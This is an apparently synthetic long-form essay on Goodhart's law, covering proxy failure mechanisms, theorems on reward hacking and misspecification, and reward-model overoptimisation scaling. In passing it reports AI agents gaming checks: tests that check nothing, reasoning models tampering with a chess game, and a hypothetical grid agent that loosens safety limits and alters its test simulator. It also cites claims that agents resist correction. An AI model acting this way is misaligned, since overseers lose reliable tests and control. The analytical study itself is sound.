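# Goodhart's Law: Can It Be Solved or Managed in Machine Learning and in Society?

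## What Goodhart's law says and what it would mean to solve it

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become a worse guide to what people care about once they start using it as a target. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who spent many years at the Bank of England, and began as a remark about monetary policy. Writers on education, medicine and management now apply it to exam results, hospital statistics and sales quotas. It also matters in machine learning because a program improves by adjusting itself to raise a numerical score, and that score is nearly always a stand-in for something harder to write down.

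People disagree about whether the problem has a solution, partly because they have different problems in mind. The law has at least three wordings.

### Three wordings

Goodhart presented his version at a conference in Sydney in July 1975, in a paper he later reprinted as *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). He wrote that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by people who want to use it for control. He was thinking of central banks, which had targeted whichever measure of the money supply best tracked incomes, after which the relationship broke down. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), his own account of the episode, he calls the sentence a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) quotes a milder statement of his, that past relationships depended on the policy of their time, so there was "no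 guarantee of their exact continuation" under a new one.

The best-known wording comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern credited the idea to Keith Hoskin, who had published a chapter on accountability the year before. Her example was the upper second-class degree, which becomes less useful for telling students apart as it becomes the expected result.

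Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on the evaluation of social programmes, reached the same idea independently and arguably earlier, as Manheim and Garrabrant note in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). Campbell held that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it becomes, and the likelier it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes" that it should be tracking.

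These are different claims. Goodhart said that a correlation will "tend to" collapse, which can happen without leaving anyone worse off. Strathern dropped "tend to" and extended the claim to every measure. Her version is the most sweeping of the three and the easiest to refute, since a single target that stayed informative would disprove it. Like Goodhart's, it concerns only the measure. If universities awarded upper seconds to nearly everybody because the teaching had become excellent, the degree class would still stop distinguishing one student from another. Campbell limited his claim to social indicators and made the effect a matter of degree, but only he asserted that the activity being measured also gets worse. His version ought to worry a minister or an AI developer most. He described his evidence as mostly anecdotal, and none of the three claims began as a demonstrated law.

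Steele also compares Goodhart's law with the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument from the same period that relationships estimated under one policy cannot predict what will happen under another. Steele thinks Goodhart's law is more pessimistic, because Lucas allowed that a model's relationships may survive a change of policy if the model is built on how rational people will react to the new policy.

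### Goal, proxy and optimisation pressure

Suppose a woman wants to get fitter and buys a step counter. Fitness is her *goal*, what she wants whether or not she can measure it. The step count is a *proxy*, a measurable substitute that she pursues instead. *Optimisation pressure* is how hard she tries to increase the proxy. If she glances at the counter now and then, the pressure is low and the count is quite a good guide to how active she is. If she sets herself a target of 10,000 steps a day, she walks more and probably gets fitter. Then her employer offers a large prize for the highest count in the office. She gives up swimming because it doesn't add to her count, and sooner or later a colleague cheats by attaching a counter to a dog.

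A *Goodhart effect* occurs when optimising a proxy weakens or reverses its link to the goal. *Overoptimisation* means pushing the proxy past the point where the goal stops improving and starts to get worse, as the swimmer may have done when she left the pool. In machine learning, the proxy is an objective that someone writes down or that a model learns from examples, and training or search optimises it. *Misspecification* is any difference between that objective and the goal.

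### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant treat the problem as one of selection. A regulator (their word for whoever uses the metric) wants a state of the world where the goal G is high. The regulator can observe only the proxy M, and so accepts only states where M reaches some threshold. Raising the threshold increases the selection pressure. They distinguish four ways the link between M and G can fail.

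*Regressional* failure comes from ordinary error in the proxy. If the proxy M equals the goal G plus random noise, then selecting for high M selects for both high G and high noise. For example, if the goal and the noise both follow bell curves and the proxy has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, an option that scores 3 points above average on the proxy will be, on average, only 2.43 points above average on the goal (the factor is the correlation squared, 0.81). The proxy overstates how good the high-scoring option is, but a higher score still predicts a better option.

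- AI: a developer samples a hundred answers from a chatbot and keeps the one that a reward model (a model that has learned from human or AI judgements to score outputs) rates highest. The winner is probably good and probably also overrated.
- Policy: a ministry copies the methods of the ten schools with the best results in one year. Some of the ten just had a lucky year.

*Extremal* failure happens when the proxy reaches values far outside the range in which anyone checked it. The original model may have been too simple, as when a curve looks straight over a short stretch. A different process may also take over, as when a wind gauge reads low in winds stronger than it was designed for.

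- AI: an agent that has to maximise test coverage, the share of a program's code that its tests run, can write tests that run every line and check nothing. The example is from *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), which also counts as extremal 2,243 recorded runs where hollow code satisfied the automatic checker.
- Policy: within the normal range, shorter hospital stays may well be a sign of good care. The very shortest stays may belong to hospitals that send patients home too soon.

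*Causal* failure occurs when the regulator's intervention breaks the path that connected the proxy to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who uses an accurate map of wind speeds to site windmills, then builds so many that they slow the wind and make the map wrong.

- AI: thorough tests are usually a symptom of careful programming. A language model told to add tests can produce the symptom without the care.
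- Policy: wedding-ring sales predict births a year or so later. In Steele's example, a government that restricts the sale of rings to slow population growth finds that couples marry and have children anyway.

*Adversarial* failure needs somebody else, with aims of their own, who reacts to the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant place Campbell's law here.

- AI: developers who compete on a public benchmark can train on its questions, report selectively or tune a model to please the raters, until the score reflects mainly that effort, as *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) describes.
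- Policy: British officials in colonial India are supposed to have paid a bounty for dead cobras, whereupon people bred cobras. The story may not be true, but the incentive it describes is real enough.

Only adversarial failure requires an agent that responds to the measure. Regressional and extremal failures need only selection, and would occur even if the regulator were choosing between inanimate objects. Causal failure requires the regulator to intervene in the world, but doesn't require anyone to respond strategically. Secrecy about the metric and penalties for cheating can therefore help against adversarial failure, but do very little about the others. In AI systems, selecting among a model's outputs is enough to produce regressional and extremal failures. If the model can also predict how its grader behaves and optimize for that, it is a second agent, and adversarial failure becomes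 possible too.

The categories are harder to separate in practice. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* classifies an agent that writes fast but unmaintainable code as "regressional", on the grounds that speed and quality diverge under hard optimisation. That looks more like an extremal failure by the definitions of Manheim and Garrabrant, who accept that the mechanisms often occur together.

### Four meanings of "intractable"

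Manheim and Garrabrant write that regressional failure "cannot be avoided", but this claim doesn't cover Goodhart's law as a whole. Calling the law intractable could mean any of four things, and *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) defends a version of each in a single chain of argument about general-purpose AI.

The mildest claim, that no proxy is perfect, is hard to dispute. Maier and colleagues point out that a learning algorithm needs an explicit mathematical function, whereas human preferences are vague and depend on context. People also disagree, and even one person's choices are rarely consistent enough to define such a function. Finite data and computing power would add errors even if the objective were right. Even a win at chess is only a proxy once it is an entry in a computer's memory, because the entry can be changed without winning. Reasoning models have tampered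 with the game in this way to avoid losing to a stronger engine. But not much follows from the fact that a proxy is imperfect. In the bell-curve example above, the proxy is almost always wrong, and picking the higher score is still the right policy at every level of pressure.

Enough optimisation of a fixed proxy can harm the goal, but mathematically it does not always do so. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless to the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, add a benign form, in which the correlation between proxy and goal fades to nothing among the top scores but the goal keeps rising. They prove that this happens when goal and error both follow bell curves and the goal varies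 more than the error. Maier and colleagues build on this work and say only that the strong form is a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI. Whether they are right depends largely on whether the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are common enough to dominate the highest proxy scores.

Some people mean that the loss is unbounded or that it is irreversible, which are separate ideas. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the expected value of the goal falls without limit, even though the proxy's error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal. This happens because extreme errors are most likely where the goal's value is lowest. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's heavy-tailed example, harder optimisation drives the goal down only to zero, its lowest possible value. Neither result shows whether the loss is permanent. The walker who loses fitness can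 go back to the pool, but a species that farmers wipe out while chasing a crop target will not return. Maier and colleagues do argue for irreversible loss, but they add the premise that capable AI agents will tend to resist correction because resisting helps with almost any objective, and a reader could reject that premise while accepting all of the statistics.

The last claim is that nobody can notice the loss in time to stop. Maier and colleagues argue that since no one can write the goal down, no one can work out how the errors are distributed or locate the breaking point beforehand. But that argument is about predicting the loss, and noticing it is easier. The walker cannot calculate the day on which extra steps will stop doing her good, but she can take her resting pulse every month. She needs some evidence about the goal that is not itself being optimized, and she needs it early enough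 to act on, because a proxy that looked excellent in a trial could fail under quite ordinary selection. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors, a proxy with a correlation of 0.9 may not justify being choosier than the top 49% of candidates, and one with 0.99 justifies being no choosier than the top 14%. Safely picking the top 1% takes a correlation of 0.99995.

What counts as solving or managing the problem depends on the claim. Solving it means making the claim false for a given system, under any pressure the system will face, without ongoing monitoring. Managing it means accepting that the claim may be true and working continually to keep the harm from using the proxy smaller than the benefit. Manheim (2020) takes the second approach in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, where he calls some forms of the failure unavoidable but still tries to improve metrics.

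| Claim | "Solved" would mean | "Managed" would mean |
|---|---|---|
| No proxy is perfect | The proxy ranks every reachable outcome exactly as the goal does | The error is small, and of known size, across the range in use |
| Enough optimisation of a fixed proxy always loses value | More pressure never lowers the goal | Someone limits the pressure or replaces the proxy while the goal is still gaining |
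| The loss is unbounded or irreversible | The design puts a floor under the loss and makes every step reversible | Severe or permanent losses remain possible, but safeguards keep them rare and limit what depends on any one proxy |
| Nobody can notice the loss in time | A reliable test locates the breaking point in advance | Independent checks on the goal catch the decline early enough to undo it |

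Goodhart's law can be managed without refuting all four claims. An imperfect proxy is tolerable if harder optimisation never makes things worse. If it does, people can still learn by trial and error, provided that the losses are modest, reversible and eventually noticed. If a loss would be permanent, management depends almost entirely on noticing the problem in time. This is a difficulty for Maier and colleagues' own proposal to limit optimisation, for instance by stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin. The margin is measured from a breaking point, which they argue nobody can locate. Their proposal can work only if someone can at least identify a level of optimisation pressure that is clearly safe.

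## The case that no fixed AI objective can escape it

Designers use proxies because they cannot write down the whole goal. People who draft contracts face the same difficulty, because they cannot foresee every circumstance and negotiating a clause for each one they can foresee would cost too much. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) extends the comparison to AI and concludes that perfect reward specification is "routinely not possible". Few researchers would dispute that. But most contracts work tolerably well despite their gaps, so a pessimist about AI still has to show that an incomplete objective will cause harm. Several groups have tried to prove this mathematically.

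### What happens to the things a proxy leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) imagine a human who can change the world only through a robot. The human cares about several attributes of the world and wants more of each, but tells the robot about only some of them. All the attributes draw on the same limited resources, so once those run out, the robot can increase one attribute only by reducing another.

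Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimisation converges on a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits ends up at its lowest possible value. The proof is short. Suppose the robot has settled on a state where some omitted attribute is still above its minimum. The robot could lower that attribute slightly without reducing its proxy score, then use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy includes. This would raise the score, so the original state wasn't final. The result holds even if the robot has no malice and makes no mistakes about how the world works.

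Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four amounts can total at most 100. The proxy includes only the first two, because they are easier to measure. As the system optimizes the proxy, total utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. The pattern is the same whichever two attributes the proxy includes. In the best possible state, all four attributes stand at 5, for a total of 20. If the system drives two of them to zero and divides everything equally between the others, those two reach about 7.1 each, for a total of only 14.1.

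A fall from 20 to 14 is a limited loss. To guarantee unlimited loss, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need a condition that the philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, calls Compactness. It requires that, for any level of utility, the set of states that are at least that good and that the resources allow is closed and bounded. Going far enough in any one direction will then either exhaust the resources or bring utility below that level. Compactness tends to hold when each extra unit of an attribute adds less utility, or takes more resources to produce, than the one before. If it holds, and some omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy will eventually push utility below any given level.

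Neth shows how much depends on that proviso. Suppose people care about happiness, *x*, and beauty, *y*, and the goal is to maximise *x* + *y*. Neither can go below zero, and resources limit the world to states where 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is *x* alone. The best state has both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. An optimiser that maximises the proxy ends up with no beauty and 2ˣ = 19, so *x* and the total are both about 4.25. That is a clear loss for people who started at (3, 3), where the total was 6, but a small gain for people who started at (2, 2), where it was 4.

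Even in the second case, the optimiser can reach a better state than the one it ends in. From (2, 2) it can raise happiness to 4 without reducing beauty, which takes the goal to 6. The resources then run out, and giving up both remaining units of beauty adds only a quarter of a unit of happiness. An optimiser with *x* as its target will still give them up.

Neth draws two objections to Compactness from examples like this. It is too weak, because it holds whether people start at (3, 3) or (2, 2), and so cannot explain why the first group loses and the second gains. The second group gains only because beauty cannot fall any lower. If it could fall to −1, the final state would be worth only about 3.3 and they would lose too. Compactness is also too strong, because no utility function with a lowest possible value can satisfy it. Passing *x* + *y* through an S-shaped curve that squeezes every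 value into the range from 0 to 1 leaves the ranking of states unchanged, and the optimiser ends in the same bad corner, but Compactness no longer holds.

He offers two conditions in its place:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every feasible state that maximises the goal, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. If so, maximising the proxy never achieves the best outcome.
- *Actual Balance*: some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and every feasible state where that feature is at its minimum is worse than today. If so, maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing.

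Minimal Balance holds from both starting points. Actual Balance holds only from (3, 3), because the best world without beauty is worth 4.25, which is less than 6 but more than 4. This is the right answer in both cases. Neither condition depends on whether utility has a lower limit.

However, Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion. The theorem guarantees that the optimiser will drive the feature to its minimum, and the condition is that any world where this happens is worse than today's. Whether the argument applies to a given proxy then depends on whether the omitted features matter that much and whether the optimiser could really push them all the way down. Neth's example is a university department that maximises its number of publications. Slightly less significance per paper might be worth accepting for many more papers, but no number of papers would make up for none of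 them having any significance. That seems right, but it is less clear that a real department would ever reach that point. Neth acknowledges that the theorem concerns only the long run and gives no rate of decline.

Leaving part of the goal out of the proxy is not always harmful. Suppose the goal is *x* + 2*y*, the resource limit is *x* + *y* ≤ 5 and the proxy is *y*. Each unit of *y* uses as much of the resource as a unit of *x* but adds twice as much to the goal, so maximising the proxy also maximises the goal. Neth uses this case to show how the argument can fail. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes a similar point about reward models and software tests: reducing a rich objective to one number does not prove that hacking must follow, because one number can be enough to rank the options in a particular task correctly. By contrast, *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated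 Research Systems* (2026) reports a newer proof by Wang and Huang that an agent must under-invest in whatever aspects of quality its evaluation omits, though this is a milder failure than driving them to their minimum.

### Proxies that count everything but get something wrong

An objective that includes every feature, but only roughly, can still fail. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study a test that lets an agent be deployed only if its values differ from human values on no more than a certain share of possible states. They call an agent's values catastrophic if optimising them harder and harder drives human value to its lowest possible level. They prove that, in a finite world where people regard no state as perfect, catastrophic values can pass the test unless it demands complete agreement. If people regard some states as perfect,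 a somewhat looser test can also rule out catastrophic values. In a continuous world, no test of this kind is strict enough to rule them out.

Their example is a railway junction with two switches and so four possible settings. People rate three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes two trains collide, at 0. An agent could agree with people about the first three but rate the collision at 1.0. It would then crash the trains because it rates that setting highest, even though it is wrong about only one setting in four.

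This theorem shows that a dangerous agent could pass the test, whereas Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem is about every incomplete proxy. An agent whose only error was to rate the second-best setting at 0.6 instead of 0.7 would also be wrong about a quarter of the states, yet it would run the railway perfectly. Cross and colleagues have shown that a low rate of disagreement is not enough to certify an agent as safe, but not how often training would produce the dangerous kind of error.

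One such error seems easy to make. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that must pass through a useful intermediate state to reach its real goal. Reaching the goal earns a large reward, *M*, but then returns the agent to an ordinary state for a very long time. The proxy might also give the agent a twentieth of *M* for being in the intermediate state, because being there is usually a good sign. The agent would then get a higher average reward by staying there and collecting the small reward at every step than by occasionally earning the large one, so it would never go on to the goal.

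### A guarantee that almost no proxy can meet

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when a designer can optimize a proxy with no risk of doing worse on the goal. They study reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing what to do in each situation. They call a proxy and a goal *hackable* if one policy can score higher on the proxy while another scores higher on the goal. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is *unhackable*, and raising the score on the proxy can never lower the score on the goal.

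"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" begins with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If the owner values the three rooms equally, a proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because the robot can never increase its proxy reward by cleaning fewer rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives more reward for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. Hackability also depends on how much each room is worth to the owner. If the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, a proxy that rewards all three equally is still unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, that proxy becomes hackable, because the robot would choose to clean the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, over the kitchen alone.

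All of this assumes that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent may also act at random, with any probabilities, then a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the goal does or rates every policy the same, which makes it useless. For example, the attic-and-bedroom proxy gives a score of 0.1 to a robot that cleans only the attic, one day in ten, and zero to a robot that cleans only the kitchen, every day. Yet the first robot is worth only a tenth as much to the owner as the second.

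The general proof relies on expected reward being linear. It is calculated by multiplying the number of times the agent can expect to take each action in each state (with later times counting for less) by the reward for that action, then adding up the results. Each reward function therefore corresponds to a direction in the space of these counts, and moving in that direction raises expected reward. If the directions for the proxy and the goal differ at all, some small step raises expected reward under the proxy and lowers it under the goal. The agent can take such a step as long as its options form a region with some volume. Restricting the agent to policies that are close to the best, or to policies that are nearly free of randomness, doesn't prevent this, because both sets still have volume.

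The result is the opposite for a finite list of policies, which has no volume. Skalse and colleagues prove that a useful unhackable proxy, different from the goal, always exists for such a list. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) slightly corrects the proof's conditions by requiring that the policies' counts not all lie on one line. It also proves a similar impossibility for agents that plan with a learned model of the world, where finite lists offer no such guarantee. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) considers the extreme case of a list with only two policies, the one a repaired proxy recommends and a trusted reference policy, and gives conditions under which the repaired proxy is unhackable.

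A hackable proxy may do no harm. If the directions of the proxy and the goal differ by one degree, a step that improves the proxy can lower the goal by at most about 1.7% of what the worst step of the same length would. A proxy that rewards the three rooms at 1, 1 and 0.9 is also hackable, but a robot that maximises it cleans the whole house. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition "clearly too restrictive". Skalse and colleagues themselves call it "arguably too strict", since it counts harmless disagreements as well as harmful ones. For example, a dishwashing robot's proxy gives no credit for solving climate change, but this does no harm, because the robot is very unlikely to find out how to solve it while learning to wash dishes. They also write that a hackable proxy is far from guaranteed to be hacked. Yet in their recommendation they say learned rewards are "almost certainly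 hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". The theorem supports the claim that these rewards are almost certainly hackable, but it doesn't show that optimising them is unsafe.

### How much a designer would have to specify

An imperfect objective might still be good enough if it contained sufficient detail. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to work out how much detail is enough. In their model, a designer has preferences over outcomes, which a true reward expresses as numbers between −1 and 1. The agent builds a proxy reward from a message the designer sends, which could be code, a list of principles or a large set of human choices between pairs of outcomes. The agent then learns how its environment works, finds the policy with the highest expected proxy reward and carries it out.

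Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two reference points. The *contemporary value* is the best expected result from a policy that uses no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a robot with an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but does little harm. The *primordial value* is the best expected result when a highly capable agent maximises an objective that has nothing to do with the designer's wishes. Such an agent might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. They place a threshold somewhere between these two values and call anything below it catastrophic, so only a competent agent is dangerous in this model.

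Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information, in bits, that the proxy must contain about the true reward if the agent is to stay above the threshold on average:

bits needed ≥ (1 / *p*) × *D*

Here *p* is attainability: the chance, averaged over the environments the agent might face, that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried. The formula uses the most attainable outcome. *D* is a KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. In this case the distributions are two biased coins, one that lands heads with a probability equal to the threshold *V*, and one with a probability equal to a baseline *b*, which is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation:

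*D* = *V* log₂(*V* / *b*) + (1 − *V*) log₂((1 − *V*) / (1 − *b*))

A simplified case in the paper illustrates the two factors. There are a million boxes of possible outcomes, and one outcome in a hundred is acceptable. The environment opens one box at random, and the agent takes the outcome in it with the highest proxy score. With an uninformative proxy, the agent gets an acceptable outcome 1% of the time. The designer wants to raise this to 50%, but has to write the proxy before knowing which box will open, so the proxy must cover every box. *D* is the information needed per box, and 1/*p* is the number of boxes.

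With a threshold of 0.5, a baseline of 0.01 and an attainability of one in a million, *D* is about 2.33 bits and the total is about 2.3 million bits. That is under 300 kilobytes, less than a typical phone photo. If the designer could communicate only by answering either-or questions, at most one bit each, they would have to give at least 2.3 million answers. This would be tedious, but a company could pay for it. The next table shows how the minimum changes with the baseline and the attainability, with the threshold still at 0.5.

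| Attainability | Baseline of 0.01 | Baseline of 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 0.3 kilobytes | 1.1 kilobytes |
| One in a million | 291 kilobytes | 1.1 megabytes |
| One in a billion | 291 megabytes | 1.1 gigabytes |
| One in a trillion | 291 gigabytes | 1.1 terabytes |

Marklund and colleagues arrive at far larger amounts. They consider an agent that maintains software for a company, where an outcome is the whole future record of prompts, data and logs. They suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the designer would need a contingency plan with millions or billions of outcomes, hence "millions or billions of terabytes". But *D* measures the information needed to pick out *an* acceptable outcome, which can be much less than it takes to describe one in full. For *D* to reach a terabyte at a threshold of 0.5, the baseline would have to be about 1 divided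 by 2 to the power of 16 trillion. That might be realistic if nearly every conceivable record is gibberish and the acceptable ones are correspondingly rare, but this is an assumption about the world that does not follow from the theorem. Marklund and colleagues do not measure the baseline or the attainability for any real system.

The threshold also matters. It can be set anywhere up to the contemporary value, so even a slight loss may count as a catastrophe. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), by the same three authors, addresses this problem. It gives the example of a robot that knocks over a vase, which leaves the world worse than it would be without the robot but is hardly a catastrophe. The paper instead measures how far an outcome falls from the value of a world without the agent towards the value of a simple course of events unrelated to human preferences. In the worked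 case above, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1, so that only severe losses count, cuts the requirement by about nine-tenths, to 26 kilobytes.

Another assumption is that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one outcome reveals nothing about any other. People's preferences aren't like that. Someone who dislikes one power cut will dislike most of them. Marklund and colleagues relax the assumption in a second theorem, where outcomes fall into groups and the agent can generalise perfectly within a group but not at all between groups. The result then depends on the attainability of a group. They argue that this needn't be any higher than the attainability of a single outcome, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments.

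If that is wrong, the bound nearly disappears. If a group contains a million outcomes, each independently attainable in one environment in a million, an agent could reach at least one of them in about 63% of environments. The factor of a million shrinks to about 1.6, and the minimum in the worked case drops from 2.3 million bits to fewer than four. Four bits would surely not be enough in practice, since the theorem gives only a minimum, but a minimum that low is no obstacle. Real preferences probably lie between these extremes. "The lights stay on and nobody has tampered with the safety equipment" describes a huge group of outcomes, and a capable agent could reach at least one of them in most environments.

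The theorem also requires that human preferences carry no information about what is attainable. A later paper by the same authors gives a reason to doubt this. Because people evolved on Earth, they want oxygen, which is available here.

The theorem is also limited to objectives that the designer fixes before the agent learns about its environment, so it does not apply to an agent that keeps learning what people want. A further restriction is that the objective must depend only on outcomes. The theorem therefore does not cover a system trained to imitate people, because its developer is judging its actions. Marklund and colleagues say in their abstract that their results apply to any objective that modern industrial AI development produces. In their conclusion, however, they concede that developers usually stop training early and deploy a model with fixed parameters, and that such a model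 is not explicitly optimising an objective of this kind. They leave open whether it behaves as if it were.

Marklund and colleagues' most concrete example is an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid, with a proxy based on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a limit. The agent reduces outages by loosening the limits, and alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. The result could be a catastrophic blackout. They acknowledge that a designer who thought of this could forbid it, but argue that nobody can list every such failure beforehand. The example is persuasive even without the theorem. But it also suggests that a short, general instruction might achieve a lot if the agent interpreted it as a person would.

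The same paper contains a more hopeful theorem, called Goldilocks' Law. It concerns an agent that is penalised for straying from the best uninformed policies, with distance measured by KL divergence. A parameter, λ, sets the weight of the proxy reward relative to the penalty, and so represents optimisation pressure. Marklund and colleagues prove that however few bits the designer can send, some proxy of that size and some λ above zero let the agent do better than the contemporary value. The only condition is that some of the best uninformed policies might turn out better than others in the real environment. Even one bit of guidance can therefore help, if the agent doesn't act on it too forcefully. The theorem doesn't show how to find the right λ, and the benefit might be tiny.

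### From imperfect objectives to a limit on optimisation

Maier and colleagues want to make that kind of restraint a principle. They argue for a limit on the optimisation of general-purpose AI in seven steps, some better supported than others.

1. Training does not produce a model that fully satisfies its objective. The shortfall is the sum of three errors: the model cannot represent the ideal solution, the training data are only a sample of what it will meet, and the training process does not find the best model available. The sum is a mathematical identity. That at least one of the errors is above zero in practice is close to certain.
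2. Nobody can write the goal down exactly, so the objective is only a proxy for it. This is not a theorem, but it is widely accepted.
3. With some patterns of error, optimising a proxy hard enough lowers the goal. Mathematicians have proved this for particular families of probability distributions.
4. For general-purpose AI, harm of this kind is the plausible default. This is a judgement. The reasoning is that the errors can grow along any of the many dimensions that the proxy leaves unconstrained.
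5. Nobody can calculate in advance where the harm will begin. This follows from the second step, if calculation is the only way to find out.
6. Capable agents will tend to preserve themselves, acquire resources and resist correction. This is an assumption. Maier and colleagues cite early signs of such behaviour in controlled experiments, and also critics who dispute that it is inevitable.
7. Developers therefore need a limit on optimisation that they set on principle. Besides stopping training early, they could restrict the size of the model so that it cannot improve past a certain point. This is a policy recommendation, and it depends on everything above it.

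The errors that arise in training support the argument less than their place at the beginning suggests, and some may even protect against Goodhart's Law. A model that falls short of the best possible proxy score has been optimised less hard, and stopping early, which Maier and colleagues recommend, works by leaving such a shortfall. They need to show that the error grows as optimisation continues and that it matters to people, and the existence of an error doesn't establish either.

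Maier and colleagues' weakest claim is that harm is the default. They say that developers cannot tell which pattern of errors they face, and that the favourable pattern needs conditions that are unlikely to hold. But not knowing the pattern is not evidence for the worst one, and they don't estimate how unlikely the favourable conditions are. The omitted-features theorem supports them better because it shows how harm can arise. When resources are short, an optimiser will sacrifice any amount of a feature its objective omits for a small gain in one it includes. This is harmful when the omitted features matter enough and the system has enough control over the world to use them up. A limit on optimisation is therefore easier to justify for a system that runs a power grid, which has a great deal of that control, than for general-purpose AI as a whole, which includes chatbots that draft emails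 and have very little.

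## The case that machine learning can manage it

The omitted-features theorem assumes that a robot can raise or lower each attribute of the world separately, limited only by its resources. Real agents choose actions, and one action usually changes many of the things people value. A baker who cares only about takings still has to make bread that people like, open on time and keep the shop clean, or customers will go elsewhere. There are probably ways to increase takings while everything else gets worse, but they take some ingenuity to find, and more as the proxy includes more measures. If the baker tracks takings, complaints and repeat visits, few changes will improve all three and make the bread worse.

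If this is right, how accurate a proxy needs to be depends on how capable the system optimising it is. At each level of capability, there is some margin of error within which optimising the proxy still roughly optimises the goal. A more capable system can break correlations that the proxy relies on, so the margin shrinks. But AI systems may also get better at learning what people want, which would reduce the proxy's error. Safety then depends on whether the error shrinks fast enough to stay within the margin.

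The argument doesn't show whether proxies will improve fast enough to keep up with the systems optimising them. A pessimist can reply that there are more ways for this to go badly than well, so the burden of proof is on the optimist. Optimists who make the argument also accept that any fixed proxy will fail once the system optimising it is capable enough. The argument's main value is practical, because it gives engineers two things to work on: limiting how hard a system optimises and improving the proxy.

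### Measuring the pressure

The simplest way to optimise a language model's answers is *best-of-n sampling*, in which a developer keeps whichever of *n* answers a reward model scores highest. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart’s law* recommends the method for studying Goodhart effects because the amount of optimisation is easy to calculate. It is the KL divergence between the answers the developer keeps and the answers the model ordinarily gives:

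KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1) / *n*

The logarithm is natural, so the divergence is measured in nats. If the developer kept only the top 1/*n* of the model's answers, the divergence would be exactly log *n*. The second term corrects for the fact that the best of *n* random answers sometimes falls below the top 1/*n*. The formula gives 0.64 nats for *n* = 4 and 3.17 nats for *n* = 64.

Pressure therefore grows slowly with the number of answers sampled. Even picking the best of 60,000 answers amounts to only about 10 nats, which is roughly where reinforcement learning starts to lower the true objective in tasks such as summarisation, according to OpenAI. Modest pressure can still improve results a lot. For WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that answered questions by browsing the web, keeping the best of four answers significantly raised human ratings, and keeping the best of 64 beat reinforcement learning.

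### The overoptimisation curve

Researchers have to measure the goal as well as the proxy to find out where the benefit runs out, and human judgements are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of those labels to train proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3 models against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

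The gold score rose at first and then fell. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, two simple curves describe the gain:

- Best-of-*n*: gain = *d*(α − β*d*)
- Reinforcement learning: gain = *d*(α − β log *d*)

The constant α reflects how much the goal improves at first, and β how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. For best-of-*n*, the gain peaks at α²/4β when *d* = α/2β. It falls to zero at twice that distance, which means four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the divergence.

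This means that overshooting the peak with best-of-*n* does fairly little harm. Suppose the peak is at 4 nats, or about 150 answers. A developer who samples 1,000 loses only about 5% of the gain, and losing all of it would take some 24 million answers. But in reinforcement learning, divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so a developer who keeps training will eventually pass the peak.

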